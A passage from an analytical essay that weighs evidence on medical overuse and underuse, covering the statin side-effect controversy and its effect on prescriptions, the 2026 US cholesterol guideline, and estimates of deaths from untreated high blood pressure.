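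*Sins of omission* also contains some evidence on severity. The reviewers rated only 27 errors as highly serious, and 26 of those were omissions. If overuse errors were rare but usually grave, they should have made up much more than 4% of the serious ones. This is the best support in either study for the claim that underuse does more harm. The number is small, but if most serious errors were overuse, chance alone would be unlikely to produce this result. The reviewers could still have overlooked harms that are hard to see in a chart, such as years of worry after an overdiagnosed cancer. And since more than 99% of the errors were not highly serious, the 95.7% figure mostly describes less serious ones.

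### Sullivan's argument

Sullivan took ratios of underuse to overuse of 4 to 1 and 22 to 1 from the two studies. He concluded that it makes no sense to design health policy around overuse alone, and he objected particularly to schemes that make doctors bear part of the cost of their patients' care. He also attacked a 2003 editorial by Elliott Fisher of the Dartmouth group. Fisher had written that Medicare spending would fall by about 30% if every region could safely practise like the conservative ones, but that quick savings were practically and politically impossible because a third of health workers would need new jobs. Sullivan thinks the country needs at least as many health workers as it has, because so much care is missing.

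His conclusion about policy is sound, because a payment scheme that discouraged all care equally would make underuse worse even if the true ratio of underuse to overuse were 1 to 1. Both studies mainly examined routine care with an agreed standard, and for that care he has good evidence that underuse is more common. The studies are much weaker evidence that overuse is a small problem, because neither could measure most of the grey zone.

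Sullivan argues that the true ratios are higher, since both studies left out people who avoid doctors. RAND excluded 863 people who had not seen a doctor or other provider in two years, and the Veterans Affairs study excluded anyone with fewer than two visits in either of the two preceding years. Leaving those people out probably had a modest effect on RAND's result. If the 863 had needed as much care as everyone else and received none, underuse would have risen from 46.3% to about 50%. A larger uncertainty comes from the thousands who declined to take part or whose records never arrived. Participants used more health care than non-participants, so the study may well have underestimated underuse.

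Hofmann (2025), in *Addressing the overuse-underuse paradox in healthcare*, argues that underuse is more visible than overuse, because patients who receive unnecessary treatment often believe that it saved them, and people rarely blame doctors for doing too much. Hofmann and Sullivan can both be right, since Hofmann describes complaints and reputations while Sullivan describes gaps in research data.

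To explain underuse, Sullivan cites a calculation that a primary care doctor would need 21.7 hours a day to give an average group of patients everything the guidelines recommend. He reasonably concludes that doctors need more time and resources, but the calculation also means that they must choose what to leave out. If they skip the least valuable items first, a large share of the lapses in a study like RAND's will be sensible omissions. However, the missing beta blockers show that doctors sometimes leave out valuable care too.

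Patients' wishes also complicate the count. Sullivan cites a study of two Ontario counties in which 85% and 91% of older people with arthritis who needed a new hip or knee had not had the operation, although it was free. Willingness to have surgery differed almost twofold between the counties. One reader replied to Sullivan that a patient who does not want an operation is not underusing anything. That is true if the patient understands the choice, but not if they refuse because of a mistaken fear.

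### The 2017 *Lancet* reviews

The reviews of underuse and overuse that *The Lancet* published together in 2017 cover much more of the world. Several researchers worked on both reviews, and they did not try to decide which problem was worse.

Glasziou and colleagues divide underuse into four stages: people cannot reach or afford care, the local system does not offer the treatment, the doctor does not provide it, or the patient does not take it. The losses accumulate from one stage to the next. More than 400 million people lacked at least one basic health service in 2013, and 143 million of the 321 million operations needed each year did not happen. In 11 rich countries, the share of people who went without some care because of cost ranged from 4% in Britain to 37% in the United States. The RAND study mainly covers the third stage. So does CareTrack, an Australian study in which adults received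 appropriate care at 57% of 35,573 eligible encounters. Studies like these leave out most of the underuse in poor countries.

Brownlee and colleagues report high rates of overuse for particular services. Experts judged 34% of knee replacements in the United States inappropriate, along with 49% of Swiss primary care referrals for upper endoscopy (a camera examination of the stomach). For stents and similar procedures in the United States, the inappropriate share was 1.1% in emergencies but 11.6% otherwise.

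Neither review totals the deaths from the problem it covers, and the two use different kinds of evidence of harm. On missed care, Glasziou and colleagues cite a study that observed deaths after Massachusetts extended health insurance to most of its residents. Deaths fell by about one a year for every 830 adults who gained cover, compared with similar counties elsewhere. On unnecessary care, Brownlee and colleagues had to extrapolate. They multiplied the rate of serious complications after hip and knee replacements, 7–8%, by the share of operations that experts thought inappropriate, and arrived at about 14,000 Americans harmed each year. This estimate assumes that complications are equally common in appropriate and inappropriate operations.

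Overuse looks like the larger problem when measured in money instead of lapses in care. Brownlee and colleagues put American spending on overuse at $270 billion or more in 2013. Glasziou and colleagues cite an estimate that failures to deliver the best care wasted between $102 billion and $154 billion in 2011. But money is a poor measure of missed care, because a patient who never gets a cheap drug and dies early may cost the system very little.

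The two reviews agree that underuse and overuse occur side by side, "even for a single person", according to the series' launch statement, reproduced in Medical Xpress' *Fixing overuse and underuse of medical care can improve health* (2017). In a Chinese study of acute diarrhoea, 57% of patients received antibiotics they did not need, while 21% of those who needed them went without. In a Korean study, most patients with terminal cancer were fed through a vein in their last week, which did them no good, but doctors had discussed palliative care with only 7%. Overuse can also cause underuse. Hofmann notes that needless appointments lengthen the wait for people who are ill, and that a woman with a recent normal mammogram may ignore a new lump.

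### Newer studies of both problems

The largest recent study to measure both underuse and overuse in one population found overuse more common, unlike RAND. Degen, Haug and colleagues (2026), in *Factors associated with potentially inappropriate medication use, medication underuse and overuse*, examined 54,296 Germans aged 60 to 74, using data from 2014 to 2019. They compared the medicines people took with a list of drugs suitable for older patients. Underuse meant having at least one listed condition that called for a drug but went untreated, and overuse meant taking at least one listed drug without a suitable reason. Of this group, 19.1% had underuse and 23.6% had overuse.

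However, the ranking depends on what counts as medication. The researchers reported vaccines separately because only about a tenth of participants had complete vaccination records. In that group, 90.6% lacked the recommended pneumococcal vaccine and 62.7% lacked the annual flu vaccine. If missed vaccines counted as underuse, underuse would be nearly four times as common as overuse. The overuse figure also leaves out drugs that were taken for a genuine condition but that the list calls questionable or best avoided at the patient's age. Of all participants, 26.1% were taking such a drug.

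The method also biases the result somewhat towards overuse. Degen and colleagues relied mostly on participants' own reports of their diagnoses and assumed a condition was absent if the information was missing. A drug for an unreported illness therefore looked unnecessary, and an illness that no doctor had diagnosed usually did not count as untreated.

Two smaller studies examined which patients get too much care and which get too little. *Inappropriate vitamin D supplementation among multimorbid older patients* covers 2,008 people with several illnesses at four European medical centres. About 34% were potentially missing a supplement they needed, and 10% were potentially taking one they did not need. Patients on more medicines were less likely to go without needed vitamin D but more likely to take it unnecessarily, as one would expect if some doctors prescribe more of everything.

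*Prescription Patterns and Adherence to GOLD 2021 Guidelines* compares the inhalers prescribed to 400 Pakistani patients with the international guideline for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a long-term lung condition often caused by smoking. By that standard, 23% received too little treatment and 20% too much. Undertreatment was more common among patients at high risk of flare-ups, and overtreatment among those at low risk.

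## Statins: side-effect fears and patients who stopped treatment

Researchers can test whether warnings about overtreatment cause missed care by studying statins, a family of drugs that lower cholesterol. This is a better test than counting missed care, which cannot identify the cause. In October 2013 a public argument about statins' side effects began in Britain. General practitioners' computers there record prescriptions automatically, so researchers could check whether patients' prescriptions changed afterwards.

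### What statins prevent

Doctors use statins for secondary prevention, in people who have already had a heart attack, a stroke or similar disease, and for primary prevention, in people who have not. *Assessment of adverse effects attributed to statin therapy in product labels* (Reith, Blackwell and colleagues, 2026) gives the typical benefit of taking an effective dose for five years. In secondary prevention, about 1,000 of every 10,000 people treated (one in 10) avoid a major vascular event, meaning a heart attack, a death from coronary disease, a stroke or a procedure to open or bypass blocked arteries. Among people at increased risk who have not yet had an event, about 500 of every 10,000 treated (one in 20) avoid one.

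Many people without heart disease have less to gain than that. Reith and colleagues belong to the Cholesterol Treatment Trialists' Collaboration, an Oxford-led group that pools individual patients' records from the large statin trials. In 2012 the group calculated the benefit for people whose five-year risk of a major vascular event was below 10%. Lowering their LDL cholesterol (the harmful kind) by 1 mmol/L with a statin prevented 11 events per 1,000 people over five years, or 110 per 10,000. The relative reduction was about 20% whatever a person's starting risk.

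### The dispute in The BMJ

Guideline writers were then considering statins for people at lower risk. In *Should people at low risk of cardiovascular disease take a statin?*, published in The BMJ on 22 October 2013, Abramson, Rosenberg and colleagues argued against this. They accepted the trialists' data but left out procedures on the arteries, which made up 35% of the events, because doctors differ in how readily they operate. That left about 7 heart attacks, coronary deaths and strokes prevented per 1,000 people, so 140 people had to take a statin for five years to prevent one.

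Abramson and colleagues also calculated that statins did not significantly reduce deaths in this group. They estimated 5% fewer deaths, with a 95% confidence interval from 14% fewer to 4% more, so a worthwhile benefit was still possible. They weighed these gains against "about an 18% risk" of side effects, given as "about 20%" in a summary box. In the same week, the cardiologist Aseem Malhotra wrote in the journal, in an article mainly about saturated fat, that 20% of patients in a "real world" study had suffered unacceptable side effects and stopped the drug.

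Both figures came from a study of routine care by Zhang and colleagues, which counted events that patients or their doctors might have interpreted as reactions to a statin. The study had no comparison group, so it could not show how many of these events the drug had caused. According to *Report of the independent panel considering the retraction of two articles*, by Heath, Evans and colleagues, an editor had asked Abramson's group for a number on harms, and the group added Zhang's number at the copy-editing stage, after peer review. A reader questioned the number as soon as the article appeared.

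That October, Rory Collins, who led the trialists' collaboration, complained to the journal's editor, Fiona Godlee, and in December he visited her. In March 2014 he took his concerns to the British media, and on 31 March he asked her to retract both articles. He feared "large numbers of unnecessary deaths, heart attacks and strokes" among high-risk patients who believed the exaggerated rates. But he marked all his submissions "not for publication", despite several invitations to reply in the journal.

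On 15 May the journal published corrections in which both sets of authors withdrew the claim. In *Adverse effects of statins*, Godlee (2014) explained that she had an interest in not retracting articles she was responsible for, so she left the decision to an independent panel. Its seven members all had some connection with The BMJ. Two statisticians, one from outside the panel, separately checked every number in Abramson's article and found only one clear error, the misuse of Zhang's study. The panel unanimously decided against retraction because the error did not compromise either article's main argument. The journal published the panel's report in August.

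That is plainly right for Malhotra's article on saturated fat. It is more debatable for Abramson's, because the claim that harm cancels the benefit needs a figure for harm, and the 18% appeared in the conclusion. Abramson and colleagues had other evidence, including an American survey in which muscle pain was 50% more common among statin users than among non-users. But people who take statins differ from those who don't, and they know what they are taking.

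The panel did not consider whether an article about low-risk people might lead high-risk patients to stop taking their tablets, because that was not part of its task. Two years later, other researchers published an answer to that question.

### Patients who stopped

Matthews, Herrett and colleagues (2016), in *Impact of statin related media coverage on use of statins*, analysed records covering about 6.9% of the British population from January 2011 to March 2015. For each month, they calculated what share of the patients whose statin prescription ran out had not received another within 28 days. They compared the months before October 2013 with the months after March 2014, when British internet searches for "statin side effects" peaked. This design, an interrupted time series, tests whether the share jumped after an event by more than the existing trend and usual seasonal changes would predict.

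After the controversy, the odds of stopping statins rose by 11% in primary prevention (95% confidence interval 5% to 18%) and by 12% in secondary prevention (4% to 21%). The statistician Kevin McConway gave the absolute figures in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study on the impact of statins-related media coverage*. The share of patients who did not renew when a prescription ran out rose from about 8 to about 9 in 100 in primary prevention, and from about 6 to about 7 in 100 in secondary prevention. McConway found the evidence convincing but the effect "pretty small".

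The two BMJ articles had not advised people with heart disease to stop. Abramson's was about people at low risk, and Malhotra had written that the evidence for statins was strongest in secondary prevention. Yet patients with heart disease were at least as likely to stop as other patients. Older patients and long-standing users were also more likely to stop, and the odds of stopping rose by 23% among people who had taken a statin continuously for more than a year.

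The proportion of people starting a statin did not fall among those just assessed as high-risk or those who had just had a first heart attack or stroke. But the odds that a patient had a recorded risk score fell by 15%, so fewer people reached the point where a doctor would offer the drug. Matthews and colleagues suggest that worried patients, or doctors who expected an argument, may have avoided the assessment. If so, the patients who were assessed were probably keener on treatment than those assessed before, which could hide a drop in people's willingness to start.

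The rate of stopping returned to its expected level after six months, but patients who had already stopped may not have restarted. To check for causes other than the controversy, Matthews and colleagues repeated the analysis on glaucoma drugs, which people also take for years to prevent harm, and found no change. The effect also disappeared when they set the date of the controversy 12 months earlier. These checks make a general change in prescribing an unlikely explanation, but they cannot rule out something else that affected only statins.

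It is less clear which part of the coverage made people stop. Collins said that the study had found harm associated with the exaggerated claims in *The BMJ*, and that the journal should take responsibility. But in March 2014 the *Daily Mail* also reported on a study that found statins did not cause major side effects, and *The Guardian* reported Collins's fear that the doubts would lead to deaths. Britain's guideline body was also about to lower the ten-year risk at which it recommended statins from 20% to 10%, which probably drew more attention to the subject. The *BMJ* articles started the argument, but the prescription data cannot separate their effect from that of the public rebuttals.

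Studies from other countries make coincidence less likely. In Australia, 28.8% more patients than expected stopped their statins in the week the television programme *Catalyst* criticised the drugs. A Danish study found that new users were less likely to collect a second prescription if negative stories had appeared soon after they started. It also linked such stories to more heart attacks and cardiovascular deaths.

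### The estimate of extra heart attacks and strokes

Matthews and colleagues estimated that 218,971 extra people across Britain stopped taking a statin in the six months after the coverage. They assumed that these people had an average ten-year cardiovascular risk of 20%, and that a statin would have cut it by 19%. If every one of them would otherwise have taken the drug for ten years, the number of extra events would be

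218,971 × 0.20 × 0.19 ≈ 8,300

But some would have died or given up the drug in that time anyway. Allowing for this reduced the total to 6,372, or one event for every 34 people who stopped. That would be the total if nobody restarted. An earlier study had found that 66% of people who stop a statin take it up again within a year. Matthews and colleagues estimated that if the other 34% stayed off it, the total would be 2,173.

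The estimate of 2,000 to 6,000 events covers cardiovascular events in general, not deaths, so Collins overstated it when he called them all "life-threatening or fatal". McConway noted that British hospitals treated inpatients for cardiovascular disease about 1.7 million times in 2013–14 alone, so even 6,372 extra events over ten years would add very little to the total.

The calculation also leaves out any benefit from stopping. Vos (2016), in *Re*, a reader's reply to the study, complained about this and about the missing figure for deaths. He calculated that even on the pessimistic assumption, there would be one extra event for every 344 people who went without a statin for a year, and guessed that most people would give up the drug if they knew that. His arithmetic is correct, but that rate amounts to one event per 34 people over ten years, and many patients would take a daily tablet to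 avoid that risk.

Counting the omitted diabetes cases would reduce the net harm from stopping statins but not remove it. The trialists estimate that statins cause about five extra diabetes diagnoses per 1,000 people over five years. If that rate continued, 218,971 people who stayed on the drug for ten years would have about 2,200 extra diagnoses, compared with the 8,300 cardiovascular events they would avoid. The actual number of diagnoses would be lower, because more than a quarter of the patients in the study already had diabetes.

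Other omissions make the estimate too low. Matthews and colleagues did not count people who missed out on a statin because they never had a risk assessment. An average risk of 20% also looks low, because over a third of the prescriptions were for people with existing cardiovascular disease. The study is good evidence that a public argument about overtreatment reduced useful care for a time, but the number of heart attacks and strokes that followed is much less certain.

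### Which side effects statins cause

Reith and colleagues tested whether statins cause the side effects listed in the drugs' leaflets. Most were listed because of reports from patients and doctors who knew that the patient was taking the drug. The cardiologist Anum Saeed, interviewed in *Why Patients Fear Statins Will Affect Their Memory* (Halpern, 2026), traces the fear of memory loss, for example, to 2012, when the American drug regulator added rare reports of forgetfulness to the label. The fears that keep people off statins therefore come partly from official warnings, not only from campaigners against overtreatment.

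The analysis combined 19 trials in which 123,940 people took either a statin or a placebo for a median of 4.5 years. Neither patients nor doctors knew who was taking which, so insomnia caused by age or by the expectation of side effects should be reported equally often in both groups, and any caused by the statin should appear as an excess in the statin group. The trialists had already confirmed that statins cause some muscle symptoms and some diabetes. Of 66 other listed effects, they found a statistically significant excess for only four: two kinds of abnormal liver test, changes in the urine, and swelling from fluid. Memory loss, depression, poor sleep and sexual problems were not significantly more common on a statin.

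| Effect | Extra cases caused by a statin |
|---|---|
| Mild muscle symptoms | About 10 per 1,000 people, mostly in the first year |
| New diabetes diagnoses | About 5 per 1,000 people over five years |
| Abnormal liver tests | 1.3 per 1,000 people a year |
| Swelling | 0.7 per 1,000 people a year |
| Changes in the urine | 0.3 per 1,000 people a year |
| Serious muscle damage | About 0.1 per 1,000 people a year |

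Together, these come to less than 3% of patients over five years, far below a rate of 18–20%. Some are test results that a patient would never notice. The link with swelling and urine changes is also doubtful, because neither was significantly more common on stronger doses. Abnormal liver tests did increase with the dose, but hepatitis and liver failure did not.

One reason for caution is that four of the 19 trials, with 38% of the participants, mainly collected serious adverse events, in some cases with a few selected others. A patient who slept badly might not appear in their data. Reith and colleagues reply that differences in recording between trials do not bias the result, because they compared patients only within the same trial. That is correct, but no comparison can include events that nobody recorded. The evidence on milder complaints therefore comes mostly from the other 15 trials,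 which set out to collect all adverse events and had 77,000 participants, still a large number.

Another objection is that the trials may have underrepresented people prone to side effects. In the Heart Protection Study, the largest of the 19, people who reacted badly to the drug may have dropped out during a run-in period before the trial proper, as its own report acknowledged. The cardiologist Héctor Bueno, in Science Media Centre Spain's *Statins cause almost none of the side effects listed* (2026), adds that such trials tend to exclude old people with several illnesses and include too few women, who made up 28% of participants across the 19 trials. He considers the analysis reassuring overall but thinks these groups may face additional risks.

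Many patients nonetheless feel worse on a statin. Carlos Guijarro, a hospital doctor quoted on the same page, attributes most of this to the nocebo effect, in which expecting harm makes people feel it, and suspects that long lists of side effects strengthen the effect. He suggests pausing the drug briefly to see whether the symptom goes away, and can offer other cholesterol drugs to patients who remain convinced that the statin is to blame. This is sensible because telling patients with aching muscles that the average effect is small does little to help them.

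The argument about access to the trial data is unresolved. Heath and colleagues concluded in 2014 that secrecy might be adding to the uncertainty about statins, and urged the trialists to release individual patients' records. In a further editorial, *Statins and The BMJ* (2014), Godlee said she had written to Collins asking whether he would call for their release. Twelve years later, the trialists still hold the records on condition that they do not share them. They refer requests to whoever controls each trial's data, usually the company that sponsored it. The collaboration's results may well be right, but outsiders cannot repeat its analysis without asking each owner for the data separately.

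### Americans who go without statins

In 2025, researchers at Johns Hopkins University and the drug company Merck found that 47% of the American adults they studied were eligible for treatment and 23% were on it. Merck has a commercial interest because it has been developing a newer cholesterol drug, enlicitide, but others report a similar gap. According to the University of Michigan's *More than half of U.S. adults now qualify for statins* (2026), an editorial estimated that about half of the adults who could have benefited from a preventive statin under earlier, more conservative guidelines were not getting one.

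Treatment is also often too weak. According to the American College of Cardiology's *Long-Term ASCVD Risk Drives Expanded Statin Eligibility By 2026 Dyslipidemia Guideline*, 79% of the 39 million Americans taking cholesterol drugs for the most strongly recommended reasons had LDL cholesterol above the recommended level. Among people with cardiovascular disease, who have the most to gain from treatment, only 26% were below 70 mg/dL, a common target.

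Public warnings explain only part of this gap. The British controversy led about one extra patient in 100 to stop when a prescription ran out, and the rate returned to normal within six months. By comparison, about half of eligible Americans go untreated. Some never see a doctor, some are never offered treatment, and others give up useful drugs because they have to pay for them. But Matthews and colleagues could detect only a sudden change, so their study would have missed a fear that built up over many years, such as the fear of memory loss.

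### The 2026 guideline and people at low risk

In March 2026, the American Heart Association and other medical societies replaced their 2018 advice with the *2026 Guideline on the Management of Dyslipidemia*. They now advise doctors to start considering statins at age 30 instead of 40, and to look at a patient's risk over 30 years as well as ten. Timothy Anderson and colleagues estimated that 87.5 million Americans without cardiovascular disease now qualify, nearly 57% of those aged 30 to 79. Eligibility rises from about 10% of people in their thirties to more than 90% of those in their seventies.

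This expansion gives critics of overtreatment a much better argument than the 18% figure did. HealthDay (2026) reports that the 21.5 million newly eligible people have an average ten-year risk of heart attack or stroke of 3.1%, compared with 6.1% among people eligible under earlier guidelines. The table applies Matthews's assumption of a 19% reduction to both groups and to the 20% risk assumed for the British patients who stopped.

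| Ten-year risk | Events prevented per 1,000 people treated for ten years | People treated for ten years per event prevented |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1% (newly eligible Americans) | 6 | 170 |
| 6.1% (Americans already eligible) | 12 | 86 |
| 20% (British patients who stopped) | 38 | 26 |

Treating 1,000 people at a risk of 3.1% prevents six events but comes with about ten cases of muscle symptoms, and perhaps as many extra diabetes diagnoses if the rate in the trials applies. That rate probably overstates the risk for people in their thirties and forties, because most of the extra diagnoses occur in people already close to having diabetes. A heart attack or stroke is also much worse than sore muscles. Still, a healthy 40-year-old could reasonably decline a statin based on these numbers, and it would be wrong to count that as underuse.

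By the same figures, more treatment would do the most good among people who already qualified under earlier guidelines, who make up about 66 million of those now eligible. If half of them are untreated and have the group's average risk, giving that half a statin would prevent about 380,000 heart attacks and strokes over ten years, compared with about 127,000 from treating all 21.5 million newly eligible people.

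The guideline's supporters answer that ten years is too short a period to consider. The largest newly eligible group is people aged 30 to 59 whose ten-year risk is below 3% but whose 30-year risk is at least 10%. According to a summary by EBSCO, doctors may consider a statin for them if their LDL cholesterol is also between 160 and 189 mg/dL. At a 30-year risk of 10%, a relative reduction of 19% would prevent one event for every 53 people treated, compared with one for every 170 people treated for ten years. But the 53 take the drug for three times as long, so the total treatment needed to prevent one event is similar, at about 1,600 years compared with 1,700.

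Considering risk over 30 years strengthens the case for early treatment only if such treatment works better than it appears to in the ten-year figures. Supporters think it does because cholesterol damage to the arteries accumulates over decades, though the evidence for this is largely observational. If 30 years of treatment cut the risk by 40%, for example, it would prevent one event for every 25 people treated. Anderson, who sat on the guideline committee, acknowledges that nobody has run a 30-year trial in low-risk people, and calls the decision about treatment a matter of preference in a "grey zone".

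Anderson's younger patients often ask why they can't put off treatment. About 80% of Americans in their fifties qualify for statins, so a 40-year-old is usually choosing between starting now and starting in about ten years. No trial has compared the two.

STAREE, an Australian trial, has improved the evidence on statins for older people. It gave atorvastatin or a placebo to 9,971 people aged 70 or over without cardiovascular disease, diabetes or dementia. The European Society of Cardiology (2026) reports that over about six years, 6.0% of the statin group had a major cardiovascular event, compared with 8.3% of the placebo group, or one fewer person with an event for every 43 treated. But the proportion who died, developed dementia or became physically disabled hardly differed, at 12.8% and 13.6%.

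Demasi (2026), in *What do statins really offer the over 70s?*, concludes that the drug did not help these people live longer or better. The claim that it did not help them live better goes too far, because avoiding a heart attack or stroke is an improvement in itself, even for someone who would have recovered without lasting disability. The trial also could not rule out a reduction of up to 16% in death, dementia and disability. But Demasi is right that preventing heart attacks is not the same as prolonging healthy life, and patients deserve to know both results.

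The guideline appears looser partly because it uses a new risk calculator, PREVENT, which gives estimates 40–50% lower than the old one, according to Guideline Central's *Dyslipidemia 2026* (2026). The same patient who scored 5% on the old calculator now scores between 2.5% and 3%. The guideline committee therefore set 3% as the risk at which doctors should begin to consider treatment, which covers about as many people as 5% did on the old calculator.

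Harvard Medical School's *Analysis forecasts more heart attacks and strokes as fewer people become eligible* describes what could have happened if the committee had kept the old thresholds. James Diao and colleagues calculated that nearly 16 million Americans would no longer qualify for statins or blood pressure drugs. They forecast 107,000 more heart attacks and strokes over ten years, and 57,000 fewer cases of diabetes over the same period. That is one additional heart attack or stroke for every 150 people who lose eligibility. The total is large because there are so many of these people, most of whom would have had little to gain from treatment.

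## High blood pressure: the largest estimate of deaths from missed care

High blood pressure, or hypertension, rarely causes symptoms, but over the years it leads to heart attacks, strokes and kidney failure. Doctors usually diagnose it at 140/90 mmHg or above. The first number is the pressure when the heart beats (systolic), and the second is the pressure between beats (diastolic). The drugs that lower blood pressure are old and cheap. Tom Frieden, who runs the American non-profit Resolve to Save Lives, says the best ones cost $5 a year per patient, according to Health Policy Watch's *Focus on Hypertension and Mental Health on Eve of UN Meeting*.

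Most people with high blood pressure go without effective treatment. The World Health Organization's *Global report on hypertension 2025* estimates that 1.4 billion people aged 30 to 79 had hypertension in 2024, a third of that age group. Only 320 million of them, or 23%, had it under control, meaning they took a drug and measured below 140/90. About 600 million did not know they had it, 160 million knew but took no drug, and 310 million took a drug but still measured too high.

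Surveys probably overstate the size of the first group. WHO tells doctors to confirm a diagnosis on two different days, but survey teams often measure people on only one, so they count some whose pressure was high just that day. The figures are still strong evidence that underuse is widespread, but they aren't evidence that warnings about overtreatment caused it. Such warnings can hardly have discouraged people from treating a condition they didn't know they had.

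WHO (2023) published the best-known estimate of deaths from undertreated high blood pressure. It announced that countries could avert 76 million deaths between 2023 and 2050 if they treated more people.

### How the model reaches 76 million

The estimate comes from *Modeling global 80-80-80 blood pressure targets and cardiovascular outcomes* (Pickersgill, Msemburi and colleagues, 2022), which simulates adults in 182 countries. It covers coronary heart disease, two kinds of stroke, and heart disease caused directly by hypertension. For each disease, the model sorts people into well, sick, dead of that disease and dead of something else, and moves some of them between these groups every year. The number who fall ill depends on how blood pressure is distributed in their country, age group and sex, and it drops when more people have their blood pressure under control.

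The estimate of that effect comes from Ettehad and colleagues' 2016 meta-analysis of 123 randomised trials, which is stronger evidence than a comparison of people with naturally high and low blood pressure.

In an example from Pickersgill and colleagues, about 556 of every 100,000 Chinese men aged 60 to 64 develop coronary heart disease each year. If the share of hypertensive men with controlled blood pressure rose from 14% to 100%, that number would fall to 472, a reduction of 15%. Smoking, weight, diet and blood pressure that is above ideal but below 140 would still cause the rest. Even perfect control would therefore prevent only a modest share of heart disease, but across billions of people that amounts to a very large number of cases.

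The 76 million is the total difference in deaths between two projections to 2050. In the first, blood pressure control keeps improving at its past rate, and yearly deaths from these diseases rise from 17 million in 2020 to 37 million in 2050 as populations grow and age. In the second, control improves faster, and yearly deaths reach 33 million in 2050. The total excludes people who would still die for lack of treatment in the second projection. But it includes the effect of cutting salt in food by 15%, which is not medical care. The salt reduction accounts for about 15% of the lives saved, so better treatment alone would prevent roughly 65 million deaths.

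In *A Leading Global Killer, Hypertension, Is Largely Undetected and Untreated*, Fletcher (2023) called the 76 million "premature deaths", which is misleading because most of the people spared would be old. Pickersgill and colleagues calculate that the faster scenario would add 0.63 years, or seven and a half months, to the remaining life expectancy of an average 40-year-old. They also compare its effect on total deaths with that of eliminating HIV, tuberculosis, malaria and deaths in childbirth. The effects are similar, but malaria and childbirth kill much younger people, so ending those deaths would save many more years of life per death prevented.

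WHO attributes 11 million deaths a year to high blood pressure, a figure often cited beside the 76 million. In the model, faster progress would prevent an average of 2.8 million deaths a year. The 11 million counts deaths relative to an ideal systolic pressure of 110–115, which WHO concedes may be out of reach with current treatments. It therefore estimates how many deaths are linked to high blood pressure rather than how many doctors failed to prevent.

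### What the model assumes about adherence and delivery

The model does not estimate separately how many patients take their tablets. It uses the share of hypertensive people whose pressure is controlled, which Pickersgill and colleagues break into three steps. If 80% of people with hypertension know they have it, 80% of those get treatment, and treatment succeeds in 80% of those, then

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51

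or about half. Patients who give up their tablets are among the 20% lost at the last step. The target therefore allows for imperfect adherence, but the model takes it for granted that countries can reach the target. It has every country improve slightly faster than the best performers did, by up to 3 percentage points a year, until control levels off at about 53%.

South Korea shows that such a rise is possible. WHO reports that the control rate there rose from 5% in 1990 to 56% in 2022, or 1.6 points a year, with national health insurance, cheap drugs and limits on what patients pay. The world would need only about one point a year to get from 23% in 2024 to 50% by 2050. But the 76 million estimate also depends on progress speeding up everywhere from 2023. In 2024, only Canada, Costa Rica, Iceland and South Korea were above 50%, and 99 countries were below 20%. Only 28% of low-income countries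 reported that all five main types of blood pressure drug were generally available, compared with 93% of high-income countries.

Reports of successful programmes can also make delivery look easier than it is. In the Western Visayas region of the Philippines, 65% of the 139,371 patients in a WHO-backed programme had their blood pressure under control. WHO calls this more than three times the national rate, but that rate covers everyone with hypertension, including people no doctor has seen. If a third of the 1.93 million adults in the programme's area have hypertension, as in the country as a whole, its 91,102 controlled patients are only about 14% of those who need treatment, though others may be getting treatment elsewhere.

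### Frieden's 50 million and the older American estimate

In September 2025, Frieden said that raising blood pressure control from 20% to 50% could save 50 million lives, Health Policy Watch reported. The article doesn't give the period or the calculation, so it is unclear why his figure is 26 million lower than WHO's 76 million. Leaving out salt would explain about 11 million of the difference, and a shorter period or a different model could explain the rest.

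In *Partnering with Countries to Scale Up Cardiovascular Disease Prevention*, Frieden gives a third figure, with the formula "50 + 30 + 0 = 100". It means that 50% control of blood pressure, 30% less salt and no artificial trans fats (a harmful fat in processed food) would save 100 million lives over 30 years. This doesn't contradict the 50 million, because two of the three measures concern food.

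Estimates for the United States also vary with what they count. In 2010, Thomas Farley and colleagues estimated that each 10-percentage-point rise in the share of hypertensive Americans on treatment would prevent about 14,000 deaths a year among people under 80. More recently, the American broadcaster KRDO reported an estimate that better blood pressure control could prevent up to 1.2 million American deaths by 2040. Counted from 2023, that is about 70,000 a year. Farley's method would require a 50-point rise in treatment to give the same number. His age limit probably explains much of the difference, since including people over 80 adds many preventable deaths.

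### Village doctors in China

A large Chinese trial tested directly whether correcting missed care saves lives. Little more than 5% of people with hypertension in rural China had it under control, according to Tulane University's *Study finds training 'village doctors' can improve blood-pressure control in rural areas*. *Effectiveness of a non-physician community health-care provider-led intensive blood pressure intervention* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2023) reports the trial, which randomly assigned 163 villages to a treatment programme and 163 to usual care. The 33,995 participants were at least 40 years old and had a blood pressure of at least 140/90, or at least 130/80 if they already took blood-pressure medication or were at high cardiovascular risk.

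Village doctors ran the programme. They typically have about three years of vocational or junior medical training, according to AJMC (2024). Under the supervision of fully trained doctors, they started patients on drugs and raised the doses in simple steps until blood pressure fell below 130/80. They also supplied the drugs free or at a discount and coached patients on their health.

After three years, systolic pressure had fallen by 23 mmHg more in the programme villages than in the others. The reductions in illness and death were large.

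| Outcome | Reduction with village doctors | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | 23% | 2% to 40% |
| Stroke | 34% | 27% to 40% |
| Heart failure | 42% | 19% to 58% |
| Death from cardiovascular disease | 30% | 17% to 42% |
| Death from any cause | 15% | 5% to 24% |

Each year, 2.40% of participants in the usual-care villages had a heart attack or stroke, were hospitalised for heart failure, or died of cardiovascular disease, compared with 1.62% in the programme villages. Over three years, that is about 23 fewer people per 1,000, or one for every 43 treated. The main recorded harm was low blood pressure, which affected 1.75% of the programme group and 0.89% of the usual-care group, or about 9 more people per 1,000. Low blood pressure can make people faint or fall, but it would have to be far worse than it usually is to cancel out the benefit.

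Patients and village doctors knew who was in the programme, but the people who judged the outcomes did not, and there is little room for bias in judging whether someone has died. It is less clear which part of the programme worked. The coaching may have helped, but the fall in blood pressure is enough to explain the result. In the trials that Ettehad and colleagues pooled, each 10-point fall in systolic pressure cut major cardiovascular events by about a fifth. At that rate, a 23-point fall should cut them by about 40%, and He and colleagues found a cut of 33%. The 76 million estimate therefore assumes a treatment effect that is roughly right, or slightly too high.

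*Population-wide impact of a pragmatic program to identify and manage individuals* reports an earlier trial in 120 Chinese villages. Village doctors treated 5,654 people at high cardiovascular risk, and the share with controlled blood pressure rose from 22% to 73%. But after two years, average blood pressure in a random sample of older villagers was no lower than in villages without the programme. The doctors had treated about 94 people per village, probably too few to lower the average. Some of the patients' improvement may also have been illusory, because people chosen for high readings tend to have lower ones next time.

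### The dispute over 130

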